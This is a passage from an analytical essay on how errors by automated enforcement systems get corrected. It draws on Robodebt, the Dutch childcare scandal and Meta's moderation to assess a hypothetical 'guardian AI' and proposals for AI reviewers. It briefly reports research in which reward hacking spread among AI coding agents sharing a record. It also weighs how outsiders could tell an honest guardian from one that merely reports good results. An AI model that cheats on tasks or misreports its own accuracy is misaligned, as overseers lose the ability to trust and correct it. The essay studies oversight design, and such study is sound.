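If the guardian's operators measure its errors by counting successful appeals, they will find at most 800 a day and report that 99.99 per cent of its restrictions are right. The true number of errors is ten times higher. The Dutch tax authority made this mistake with the CAF 11 parents who had not objected.

The accuracy rates that platforms publish are no more reassuring. Facebook reported that its automated moderation was 100 per cent accurate after rounding, but it caught only 52 per cent of the content that broke the rules. YouTube reported 98.9 per cent accuracy for user content, but its system caught only 0.15 per cent of violations. A system can miss violations and still score this high because most posts are harmless, and leaving them up counts as accurate. The accuracy rate is therefore of little use in judging how the system treated people whose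 posts it removed.

A more useful measure is precision, the share of flagged items that really did break the rules. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6 per cent. At that rate, about 6.2 million of the 258.7 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative in the half-year would have been wrong. But it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, even though many users whose posts were wrongly removed will not have complained. The comparison is rough, because some complaints concern posts that TikTok left up and the precision figure covers only automated moderation, but the two numbers are still hard to reconcile. Trujillo and colleagues found similar conflicts throughout the platforms' reports and advise caution in using them.

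Outsiders could test this prediction by checking a random sample of restrictions that nobody had appealed. In the example, a sample of 13,000 would be a year's work for the AAT and would contain about 12 wrong restrictions. If the operators published an error rate based on such samples, the prediction would be false.

### A shared error will reach everyone before the first ruling

Robodebt was slow by the standards of software. When Carney first ruled, about 20 months after the scheme began, most of the harm was still preventable. A guardian AI could apply a new rule worldwide on the day it adopted the rule.

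Suppose one faulty rule causes half of the 8,000 daily errors. If the first appeal takes 65 days, the average at Appeals Centre Europe, the rule will have produced 260,000 wrong restrictions by the time of the decision. The restrictions may also cause immediate damage. A Robodebt recipient could get the money back years later, but a laboratory cannot recover cell cultures it has had to destroy.

Meta has made a small error of this type. It keeps banks of images that break its rules, and software finds matching copies and can remove them automatically. Someone at Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank. The software then took down copies across the platform, which the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) calls a "mass and disproportionate removal".

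The prediction would fail if most of a guardian's shared errors were discovered while they still affected few people. For example, the guardian could try each new rule in one region and wait for the first appeals. That would work for routine rules, but a guardian that had just discovered a cheap way to make a dangerous virus could not reasonably wait two months before restricting it elsewhere.

### Individual victories will help only the people who win

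According to the Oversight Board, 215 people appealed the removal of their copies of the cartoon, and 210 won because a reviewer decided that it broke no rule. The image nevertheless stayed in the bank, and the software kept removing it until the Board took up the case. Meta reversed the remaining removals only after that.

This is the same pattern as in Robodebt. The Australian department had a motive for containing its losses, but Meta had little to gain from suppressing a cartoon. In Meta's case, the more likely explanation is that the appeals process changed the status of a post and nobody was responsible for checking why the post had come down.

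The Board recommended that Meta re-examine any banked image with a high rate of successful appeals. Meta agreed only in part, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. In general, Meta has committed to carrying out the Board's decisions on single posts but may disregard its wider recommendations, as Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* explains.

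Meta adopts many of the Oversight Board's recommendations. By the Board's count, 74 per cent of its 317 recommendations were complete, in progress or, according to Meta, already part of its work, though published evidence showed that Meta had fully implemented only 60 of them. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes one general improvement, which is that Meta now notifies nearly all users whose content it restricts for breaking local law. So a review body without binding power over general rules can still have some effect on them if the company is willing.

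This prediction is easy to check for a guardian AI. After someone wins an appeal against a rule, observers could count how many restrictions of the same kind the guardian imposes over the following week, and how many old ones it lifts without a further appeal. The prediction would be wrong if a win regularly ended the whole class of errors. Rulings with such a general effect are also dangerous because they can spread a bad rule, as the Dutch Council of State's rulings did.

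### Mass redress will make mistakes in both directions

Once a large error is known, the people it affected want a quick remedy, and a quick remedy needs a simple test. The Dutch quick test missed thousands of victims and paid some people who were not victims. Australia's blanket refunds also went to people who had been overpaid.

The default decisions at Appeals Centre Europe are similarly rough. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but saw the relevant content in fewer than 150, and it sided with the user in only 35 per cent of those. If the rest were similar, about two thirds of the users who won by default would have lost a proper review. The few reviewed cases may not be typical, but they suggest that many of these users had broken the rules.

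Governments can accept such errors when they cost a few thousand dollars each, but a guardian AI would find that much harder. Suppose it discovers that a bad rule led to 100,000 blocks and lifts them all. If one in a thousand had been stopping real weapons work, it lets 100 dangerous projects resume. If it reviews each case first, 99,900 wrongly blocked people have to wait, as the Dutch parents did.

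This prediction could be wrong if a guardian AI kept better records. The Dutch agency had to reconstruct what officials had done ten years earlier from incomplete files. A guardian that stored all its evidence could rerun every case under the corrected rule in an afternoon. Outside checks of a random sample of cases would count against the prediction if they found few people wrongly released and few wrongly kept under restriction.

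### Correction will come from outside the appeal system

Lawsuits brought directly in the Federal Court, rather than tribunal appeals, ended Robodebt. In Croydon, too, one High Court case did far more than the adjudicators. The Dutch scandal fits this pattern less well, because the highest appeal court eventually dropped its own rule, though only after criticism from a law professor. Redress for the families then required a parliamentary inquiry and the fall of a cabinet.

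Reviewers see one case at a time and usually apply the system's own rules to it. Stopping a whole scheme requires someone who can question the rules and make those in charge face consequences for keeping them. In both countries, courts, journalists, members of parliament and voters could do this.

They might be powerless against a guardian AI. Goertzel's nanny would control robots and worldwide surveillance, and its strongest concession to outside opinion protects only large majorities. In the example above, the guardian wrongly restricts about 2.9 million people a year, less than 0.04 per cent of the world's population. Those people could never form a majority, and most others would have no experience of the problem.

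The Oversight Board is a mild example of review without power. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States. Dawn (2025) reported that three months later the Board called the decision hasty and recommended that Meta study the replacement. The campaigner Jan Penfrat told Dawn that effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster" and have the power to make systemic changes. Judging by Robodebt, that power matters most.

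This prediction would be false if a guardian's ordinary appeal body struck down a general rule in response to a single complaint, and the guardian stopped using the rule without pressure from anyone else.

### How a guardian AI could do better than a welfare agency

A capable guardian AI could be far more accurate than either agency. At 99.9999 per cent accuracy, it would impose eight wrong restrictions a day worldwide. But it would be hard to know whether it had reached that level. Payslips can show what someone earned in a fortnight, but when a guardian stops a chemist who might have made a weapon, nobody can observe what the chemist would otherwise have done. A reviewer can check whether the guardian identified the right person and the right chemicals, but has to take much of the forecast on trust.

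Unlike the Australian and Dutch agencies, a guardian AI would not need to raise money, so it would lack one strong reason to keep a bad rule.

Caution could have a similar effect, though. If the guardian considers a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, it should block any act with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Near that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 people it blocks are harmless, yet each block is correct under the rule. A reviewer who applies the same rule will reject all their appeals, much as Dutch judges rejected appeals from parents who were missing a few receipts. The assumption of 99.9 per cent accuracy hides this problem, because "right" can mean that the person was dangerous or only that the guardian followed its policy.

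The ability to reverse every similar case at once is an advantage over the Dutch recovery operation, at least for shared errors. But the cartoon case shows that this ability can go unused. Meta's software could find every copy of the image to remove it, and Meta could presumably have used the same matches to restore the copies, but it did not do so before the case reached the Board.

A guardian could also look for its own mistakes. The Australian department never estimated how many of its debts were too high. A guardian could recheck old restrictions every night and reopen cases for people who had never complained. Extra tribunal members could not help these people, because they did not appeal. The guardian would also know where to reach them, whereas Centrelink sent letters to old addresses.

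Explaining its decisions would be harder for a guardian AI because, unlike the Dutch benefits office, it would have a good reason to withhold details. If it explained exactly why it blocked an order for DNA, a weapons maker could learn how to avoid the next block. But people who cannot learn the reason for a decision will struggle to dispute it, even if the system is honest.

If the guardian is both honest and competent, two of the predictions should fail. It would check cases that nobody had appealed and publish what it found, so it would not treat a lack of appeals as evidence that its decisions were correct. A successful appeal would also help everyone in the same position, because the guardian would be willing and able to correct the rule.

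Two others would weaken. Shared errors would be rarer and end sooner, but an urgent new rule could still affect everyone before the first appeal. Mass redress would be quick and precise where the facts were on record, but would still involve guesswork where it depended on what people might have done.

Even an honest and competent guardian would still need correction from outside, because it can have a mistaken idea of what counts as dangerous. It will then use the same idea to search its records and find nothing wrong. The judges at the Council of State were skilled lawyers, but they debated the all-or-nothing rule twice and still kept it. People outside the guardian would also need some way to tell an honest system from one that merely reports good results, and a way to act if they found that the system was dishonest.

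## Could AI reviewers supply the missing capacity?

The estimate that a guardian AI would need 30,000 reviewers was for human reviewers. But if software can impose eight million restrictions a day, other software can read as many files, and an appellant could have an answer within minutes. Faster rulings would also limit the damage from bad rules. In the earlier example, a faulty rule caused 260,000 wrong restrictions because the first ruling took 65 days. A ruling on the first day that applied to everyone would have kept that to 4,000 or fewer. An AI reviewer could also check decisions that nobody had appealed.

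### What AI already does in courts and agencies

Language models have become very good at applying a clear rule to undisputed facts. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The task was a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, with versions that varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the human judges but not the model, which followed precedent. Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compared a later model, GPT-5, with judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time.

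Newer models cannot improve on 100 per cent, but a reviewer that strictly follows the law only helps appellants who have the law on their side. If given the Social Security Act, it would probably have set Robodebt debts aside for the reason Carney gave. In the Netherlands, it would have followed the Council of State's ruling of April 2014 and left the parents with nothing, and it would not have had the doubts that led the Rotterdam court to resist.

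Some agencies want AI to draft decisions for a person to approve. In Nevada, people who appeal a decision about unemployment benefits get a hearing before a referee, a state employee who then writes a ruling. The state has bought a Google system that reads the evidence from the hearing, checks it against the law and drafts the ruling. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reported officials' claim that the system had made the process four times quicker. But a later article, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, reported that the agency had been testing the tool on old appeals and was only then about to introduce it.

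The tool takes about five minutes to produce a ruling, and the referee's check adds 10 to 30. Without the tool, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. A simple case could therefore become slower, while one that used to take three hours would take about 35 minutes. The hearing takes as long as before.

Nevada's contract requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or overlooked documents, and the agency's director says these problems have been fixed. Checking the tool against staff judgment cannot reveal mistakes that the staff share. If Centrelink had asked its compliance officers to check such a tool's drafts in 2016, they would have marked one based on averaged income as correct. The share of rulings that an outside court later reverses would be a better measure.

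The most careful trial of AI-assisted review concerns debt lawsuits that the defendant never answers. The creditor can then ask for a default judgment, which a court should grant only if the paperwork meets certain requirements. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases. Court attorneys there check up to 30,000 requests a year and have about four minutes for each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Four per cent had defects that should have prevented it, such as an expired time limit, and 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum awarded.

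The researchers then built an AI assistant and tested it with 66 law students. Students who used it were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster than those who did not. It helped most when they had to search many pages, cutting errors by up to 62 per cent.

These are real gains, but they would not multiply a court's capacity. The research assistants who audited the cases needed 14.1 minutes for each. If the tool saved them a quarter of that time, a thorough check would still take more than ten minutes, over twice what the attorneys now have. Much larger savings would require letting the AI decide alone. APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission* reports that Australia's national workplace tribunal rules out letting generative AI decide alone, although it uses AI to help its staff sort workplace agreements.

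### AI also makes it easier to appeal

AI may also add to the workload of reviewers. People who have lost their jobs now use chatbots to write their claims to the Fair Work Commission. In *Exposure draft of the Commission's Guidance Note*, its president, Hatcher (2026), expected the Commission's workload to have grown by more than 70 per cent in the three years to mid-2026. Hatcher inferred that AI was the main cause, because claims stopped rising and falling with the labour market at about the time that AI tools became popular, and AI-generated language became widespread in applications.

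The Commission then paid for research, which Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) summarises. About 40 per cent of the applicants surveyed said they had used AI. AI had lowered the administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers that used to stop some people from filing. Many people with a Robodebt debt gave up when they faced similar barriers.

The Commission roughly estimates that the share of dismissed workers who contested their dismissal rose from 75.6 to 84.4 per cent in a year, Dynamic Business reports. The share who did not contest it fell by more than a third. The estimate includes people whose dismissal was fair, and Hatcher warned that chatbots can be unrealistically optimistic about someone's chances.

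The tribunal has to handle the extra claims while cutting its budget by about 11 per cent (QLS Proctor, *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit*, 2026). It has also shortened its settlement conferences (So, *Shortened settlement conferences at Fair Work Commission driven by heavy caseloads*, 2026). Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses AI to prepare a document for the tribunal has had to disclose this and confirm that they have checked the contents.

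British complaint bodies report similar pressure. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government departments and the health service in England, told a committee of the UK Parliament that it could see the effect of AI tools in its casework. In April it had more than 3,300 cases in its queue. Without action, it expected the queue to grow to more than 5,500 in 2026–27 and people to wait over 12 months for a caseworker to take up their complaint, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

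In England and Wales, people filed 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026 for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. At that pace the year's total would be 5,260, 44 per cent more than the 3,647 in 2025. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) puts the increase at 36 per cent, apparently because it divides by the average of the two years' totals. The judge in charge of the court that hears these cases suspects that people without lawyers are using AI. Guy and Tomlinson are more cautious, because many things affect the number of applications and the court was nearly as busy in the mid-2010s.

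Other courts have rising caseloads but little evidence of the cause. Britain's employment tribunals had about 70,000 open single claims in June 2026, but EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) notes that judges call the evidence for AI's role anecdotal. The Fair Work Commission has the strongest evidence of these bodies because it surveyed its applicants and compared its claims with the labour market.

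In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases in the US federal courts. The share brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.33 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 16.94 per cent afterwards, though the study cannot show that AI caused the increase. In social security cases, the closest category to a Robodebt appeal, the share fell by 2.31 percentage points. Complaints whose wording suggested AI use cited more law and more often came from first-time filers, but they were no more likely to win, and courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others.

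### More appeals, but no more corrections

Take again the hypothetical agency with 40,000 wrong decisions out of 100,000 and reviewers for 3,000 appeals a year. Suppose that chatbots raise the share of people who appeal from 5 to 30 per cent among those with a wrong decision, and from 1 to 10 per cent among the rest. The agency now receives

40,000 × 0.30 + 60,000 × 0.10 = 12,000 + 6,000 = 18,000 appeals.

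| Scenario | Appeals | Wrong decisions corrected in the year | Waiting for a human at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 2,600 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Chatbots, human reviewers only | 18,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Chatbots, and an AI reviewer decides first | 18,000 | about 11,700 | 150 |

In the second scenario, 10,000 more people with a wrong decision appeal, but the reviewers correct no more decisions than before. They still hear 3,000 cases, but the share that are justified falls from more than three quarters to two thirds, and the queue at the end of the year would take them five years to clear. Courts in this position will want to ration their attention. In October 2026 a Canadian appeal judge, Susan Griffin, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

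In the third scenario, the AI reviewer is right 95 per cent of the time and half of the people who lose ask for a human hearing. The AI corrects 11,400 wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 300 correct ones. Of the 6,300 people who lose, 3,150 ask for a hearing, only slightly more than the human reviewers can manage. More than 28,000 wrong decisions still stand, nearly all because nobody appealed, but the AI reviewer has done most of the extra work.

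### Would the reviewer repeat the enforcer's mistakes?

The third scenario also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agency's, which is doubtful if both are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions from public leaderboards and on a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

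Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and substantially higher between more accurate models. A guardian AI and its reviewer would presumably both be very accurate, so using another company's model as the reviewer might help less than hoped. However, exam questions are very different from appeals, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone who half understands the question.

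The 60 per cent figure covers only cases in which both models failed. For review, it matters more how often the second model fails when the first has failed. Suppose a reviewer checks all 8,000 of the guardian's wrong restrictions in a day, repeats some share of the errors and catches 95 per cent of the rest.

| Share of the guardian's errors that the reviewer repeats | Wrong restrictions left after review |
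|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| 10% | 1,160 |
| 50% | 4,200 |
| All | 8,000 |

Even a 10 per cent overlap nearly triples the number of errors that survive. In the third row, 4,000 of the 4,200 surviving errors come from the overlap, so improving the reviewer's accuracy on the other errors would make little difference.

Two different models can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same material. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that the Nevada tool looks up the law and previous appeals. Using previous appeals makes its rulings consistent, but a Dutch tool of the same design would have found hundreds of judgments in favour of the all-or-nothing rule. The guardian's operator might also choose the reviewer, much as the Dutch state secretary appoints the committee that reviews objections in the recovery operation.

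Letting the systems see each other's work carries a further risk. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating spread between AI coding agents that shared a record. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat in that record, 59 of 172 agents still cheated.

### Does a human signature help?

Nevada addresses such worries by requiring a person to approve every ruling. The Los Angeles audit shows that approval can mean little when time is short. It included 92 cases chosen only because a creditor had requested a default judgment, after the researchers left out two that had failed earlier for administrative reasons. The court granted all 92 requests, although about one in 25 judgments in the whole audit should never have been issued. The requests came from companies that buy debts, so the result is better evidence about four-minute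 reviews than about trust in machines.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without really checking it, can add to the problem. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to follow its wrong recommendations. Explanations that direct people to the evidence can reduce this effect, so the Los Angeles assistant highlights the passages in the court file that support each recommendation. The students who tested it had more time than court staff do. That probably improved the results of those working without AI, but it also gave those using the assistant a better chance to catch its mistakes.

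Highlighting helps a reviewer catch a misread contract or a missing date. It would have done little to help a Robodebt officer, because the mistake came from averaging the tax office's figures, not from the figures themselves.

A tool that is right nine times out of ten also gives people a reason to stop checking it. A Nevada referee who signed every draft unread would usually be right and would save up to half an hour per case. State senator Skip Daly predicted how this would happen: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law paper, says that busy judges may struggle to spot an AI's mistakes among so much plausible text. It adds that human decisions vary with tiredness, mood and the time of day, so AI does not necessarily make matters worse.

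Outsiders also can't easily tell when someone has signed a decision carelessly. In 2026, a Canadian decision overturned an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance if the text had no glaring mistakes, such as invented cases.

Human approval also brings back the shortage of reviewers. Suppose an AI reviewer checks all eight million of the guardian's daily restrictions, again with 95 per cent accuracy, and a person must confirm each proposed reversal. The AI flags 7,600 errors but also 399,600 correct restrictions. Checking all these flags at the pace of English traffic adjudicators would take more than 150,000 people, five times as many as hearing the appeals. If the AI wrongly flagged only one correct restriction in a thousand, about 5,800 people would be enough,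 and roughly half the flags would be real errors. A low rate of false alarms therefore matters as much as a high rate of detection when checking cases that nobody has appealed.

### Testing a reviewer before relying on it

The evidence so far suggests which mistakes an AI reviewer would find.

| Mistake | Likely result of AI review |
|---|---|
| Overlooked document, wrong sum, mistaken identity | Usually found, if the correct information is in the file |
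| Agency practice that contradicts a clear law | Probably found, if the reviewer works from the law and not the agency's manual |
| Harsh rule that the highest court has approved | Repeated |
| False entry in a database that both systems use | Repeated |
| Mistaken forecast that someone is dangerous | Often repeated, if the two models reason alike |

An AI reviewer could thus handle many one-off errors in place of human reviewers. It might also have caught Robodebt's shared error, but probably not the Dutch one.

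Overall accuracy would not show the difference, just as it did not show how much the platforms missed. A better test would start with several thousand cases whose correct outcomes neither system has seen. People independent of both developers would have to establish those outcomes. In the Los Angeles study, three trained law students assessed each case separately and settled their occasional disagreements by majority.

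The testers would run the enforcer on all the cases and collect its mistakes. They would then plant the same number of mistakes, such as a wrong date or a missing payslip, in decisions the enforcer had got right. The reviewer would see both sets, mixed with correct decisions so that it could not succeed by rejecting everything. If the reviewer caught 95 per cent of the planted mistakes but only 50 per cent of the enforcer's own, the two systems would probably share a weakness. Some of the gap might arise because the enforcer had failed on cases that are hard for anyone. Human specialists could check this by taking plenty of time to review a sample. If they found mistakes that the AI reviewer had missed, difficulty alone would not explain the gap.

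Shared errors in the rules need a separate test. The testers could write a fictional benefits law and an agency manual that contradicts it, without pointing out the contradiction, and see whether the reviewer notices. Robodebt would be a poor example because current models were presumably trained on accounts of it. A second version could add a higher court's ruling in favour of the manual, to test whether the reviewer follows the ruling but still reports the conflict to a human.

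Neither test works for forecasts of danger, since nobody can establish the correct outcomes. For everything else, the results could determine which appeals to give the AI. An AI that found the planted mistakes but accepted the faulty manual could handle a dispute about a missing payslip, but a challenge to income averaging should go to someone else.

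## Which rules would keep enforcement within reach of review?

A reviewer, human or AI, can correct only the cases it sees, and its rulings help other people only if the enforcer applies them more widely. Rules that bind the enforcer could bring more cases to the reviewer and make the enforcer apply each ruling to similar cases. Since the scandals, Australia and the Netherlands have adopted weak versions of some of these rules, but nobody has tried them all together.

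### A ceiling on new sanctions

A law could limit an agency's sanctions to the number its reviewers could handle. If reviewers can decide C appeals a year and a share a of the people sanctioned appeal, the ceiling is C/a sanctions a year. The ceiling is mainly meant to prevent queues, but it also limits how many people the same error can affect before anyone notices it.

The hard part is choosing *a*. The table shows the ceiling for Robodebt if the AAT had spent all 13,000 of its annual decisions on these debts.

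| Assumed share of people who appeal | Demands allowed per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 800 (rulings on averaging per unlawful debt) | about 10 million |
| 10% | 130,000 |
| 75% (the CAF 11 parents) | about 17,000 |

If the ceiling were based on an agency's actual appeal rate, the agency could raise the ceiling by discouraging appeals. It is safer to use the rate among people who had good help, such as the CAF 11 parents. That gives a ceiling of 17,000 demands a year, close to the 20,000 cases that Centrelink staff used to investigate by hand each year. Under that ceiling, Robodebt would have reached about 75,000 people by November 2019 instead of more than 400,000.

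The safer choice would sharply limit how many restrictions a guardian AI could impose. Ten thousand human reviewers working as fast as English traffic adjudicators could decide about 27,000 appeals a day. If 1 per cent of restricted people appealed, the AI could impose about 2.7 million restrictions a day, a third of the eight million in the earlier example. At the CAF 11 rate, it could impose only 36,000. A limit this low makes sense only for restrictions the world can do without.

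### A duty to follow a ruling or appeal against it

Suppose an agency that lost on a point of law had 60 days to appeal or apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. After Carney's ruling of 8 March 2017, the Australian department would have had to choose by 7 May. An appeal would probably have brought income averaging into public view, and applying the ruling would have ended the scheme two and a half years early.

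The department could still have avoided a ruling by cancelling the debt first, as it tried to do with Madeleine Masterton. So the tribunal would need the power to decide a legal question even after the agency drops the claim, if other people's cases depend on the answer.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended two weaker measures: a system for showing important rulings to senior officials, and better training for the lawyers who advise on appeals. The government accepted both. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Services Australia must notify the Department of Social Services of significant decisions and report every month on active cases. It should now be harder for a secretary to stay unaware of hundreds of lost cases, but the secretary has no deadline for acting on them.

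The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the AAT in October 2024, can do more to settle a disputed point. Its president can refer a case that raises an important issue to a Guidance and Appeals Panel. Other members must take the panel's decision into account in similar cases, but the decision does not cancel anyone else's debt.

In the Netherlands, a duty to either follow a judgment or appeal against it would have made no difference before 2019, because the benefits office appealed against the Rotterdam judgments and won.

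A guardian AI would need a much shorter time limit. If a faulty rule causes 4,000 wrong restrictions a day, a 60-day limit allows another 240,000 after the first ruling, while a two-day limit allows 8,000. Two days may be realistic for software that can change a rule everywhere at once.

### Published rulings and a count of similar ones

The 2024 act that set up the new tribunal requires it to publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for policy, as the government promised in its 2023 response to the Royal Commission. Someone still has to recognise that a decision is significant, and the first ruling against a scheme can look like a dispute over one person's payslips.

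A count of similar rulings requires less judgement. The tribunal would record the ground on which the agency lost each case and publish the totals, and a fifth loss on the same ground might trigger a report to parliament. Tribunal members doubted averaged debts in 431 decisions over about seven years, or about five a month. Even if the first cases came in more slowly, parliament would have received a report years before the scheme ended. People with similar debts would also have learned from the published totals that appeals against averaging usually succeeded.

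The government also revived the Administrative Review Council and told it to spot systemic problems early. The old council lost its funding in the same budget that introduced Robodebt, so it would be unwise to rely on a council alone. A total that the tribunal must publish every month is harder to drop quietly.

If a guardian AI published full rulings, a weapons maker could learn from them how to avoid the next block. The reviewers could instead publish which rule failed and how often, without the technical details.

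### Automatic correction of all like cases

Under this rule, the agency would search its own records for everyone affected by a rejected method and correct their cases without waiting for them to apply. Australia did this for Robodebt in 2020. Croydon Council made drivers claim their refunds, and most had not done so eight months later.

Although Dutch case handlers had to read receipts before they could correct a debt, the benefits office could first have suspended every demand based on the all-or-nothing rule and then worked out what each parent owed. Parents would still have waited, but no bailiff would have come in the meantime.

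Automatic correction can also spread a bad ruling. One safeguard is to extend a ruling to everyone in the same position only if it favours the appellant. This would have done little for the Dutch parents, because the benefits office could still have appealed against each judgment in their favour. They needed the highest court to interpret the law differently.

The Netherlands has tried to give reviewers better law to apply. In 2020 parliament added a hardship clause, which it had once rejected, to the law on income-related benefits. In February 2022, in a case about closing a home because of drugs, the Council of State announced that judges would examine more closely whether a measure was suitable, necessary and balanced. In early 2024 the government consulted on draft changes to the General Administrative Law Act that would give people more room to correct honest mistakes. A parent who was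 €296 short would have gained more from such changes than from a faster appeal.

One-sided correction is riskier for a guardian AI, because lifting 100,000 similar blocks might let some real weapons projects resume. The guardian could lift the minor restrictions immediately and have reviewers re-examine the rest before taking any new appeals.

### Random audits that do not wait for an appeal

Of these rules, only audits directly find errors affecting people who never complain. If a share e of decisions is wrong, an auditor who checks about 3/e randomly chosen cases has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. That is about 300 cases if 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, and 3,000 if 0.1 per cent are. Every debt based on averaging was unlawful, so a handful of Robodebt files would have been enough to reveal the problem, provided the auditor checked them against the Social Security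 Act rather than the department's manual.

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, or giving the job to an existing one. The government agreed in 2023 to consider both options. It also promised the Ombudsman direct access to agencies' records, so investigators would no longer depend on officials to search for documents. An auditor needs the same access, since officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt in 2017.

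Checking a sample of 3,000 guardian AI cases a day would take about 1,100 people working at the pace of traffic adjudicators, far fewer than the 30,000 needed to hear every appeal. The sample should include extra cases involving the most severe restrictions, where each error does the most harm.

### Deadlines with consequences

The strictest consequence of a missed deadline is that the appellant wins. Dutch law already has such a rule for some applications, mainly for permits. If the authority does not decide in time, the applicant gets the permit. The rule did not cover the objections in the childcare scandal. If it had, 160 late objections in the CAF 11 case would have succeeded automatically.

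Some of those parents would have won money they were not entitled to. That is tolerable when the average demand is about A$4,000, as in Robodebt, but less so when a case involves €100,000. A default also gives the agency a reason to reject appeals hastily just before the deadline, so auditors would have to check rejections too.

A penalty payment is milder because it leaves the decision open. The Dutch experience suggests that penalties work where an agency can hire more staff, and otherwise mostly add to its costs. Fines might not influence a guardian AI. A better penalty would lower the ceiling, for example by cutting the next day's allowance of minor restrictions by ten for every overdue appeal. The person waiting should still receive money, because a lower ceiling does not compensate them.

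### Did Australia apply the lessons in 2026?

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by government. The attorney-general's department consulted on one in late 2024. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) complained that the government had published nothing about the plan since the consultation. By 2024, 46 legal provisions allowed computers to make decisions, many without safeguards.

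A change to the Privacy Act due to take effect on 10 December 2026 will make agencies disclose what kinds of personal information their automated decisions use. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would go much further, but Parliament has not passed it. The bill would make agencies assess risks in advance and explain decisions, and would let the Ombudsman audit their systems, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks parliament.

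A law on disability support tested the government's promises more directly. Ministers introduced the bill mainly to slow the growth of spending on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), but it also allowed computers to make decisions. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). People with Disability Australia's *PWDA slams Senate Committee’s Recommendation to Pass NDIS Bill* (2026) reports that more than 4,500 people and organisations took part in the Senate inquiry, and that the committee recommended only that the bill proceed. It became law on 20 August, and the Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force.

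The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says that the agency running the scheme needs automation because it handles more than 660,000 payment claims a day and cannot process them all by hand. A computer may, for example, reject a claim that exceeds the funding in a person's plan. Before a computer can make a decision that involves judgement, the agency's chief executive must list objective circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. Cases outside the list go to a human. The chief executive must publish the list at least seven days before adopting it, and official notices must state when a computer made the decision.

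These safeguards might not have stopped Robodebt. Income averaging is an objective method, so a computer could have applied it. Publishing the method from the start would have given lawyers an earlier chance to object, but the government kept averaging for almost three years after the public outcry.

The chief executive must also take all reasonable steps to ensure that the computer's decisions are valid, but failing to do so does not in itself invalidate them. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing argues that people need to be able to rely on thousands of automated decisions a day, and that courts can still review them. A participant can challenge a decision that breaks the law, but nobody can overturn a whole batch just because the agency never tested the program.

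The act makes correction possible but slow. If the computer gets a decision wrong, the chief executive can replace it and backdate the new one. Brennan and colleagues point out that no other official may do this, and that the chief executive does not have to consider every request. If the computer wrongly decided one in 10,000 of the 660,000 daily claims, the chief executive would have 66 to correct each day, which leaves about seven minutes for each in an eight-hour day. People could fix some of these errors by claiming again.

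Computer decisions carry the same review rights as human ones. Some critics exaggerated, including Weisenberger (2026), who wrote in *Robodebt encore?* that the law removes the right of appeal. The act also lets the chief executive review the computer's decisions, which addresses at least part of Brennan and colleagues' fear that staff could not internally review decisions that legally count as the chief executive's own.

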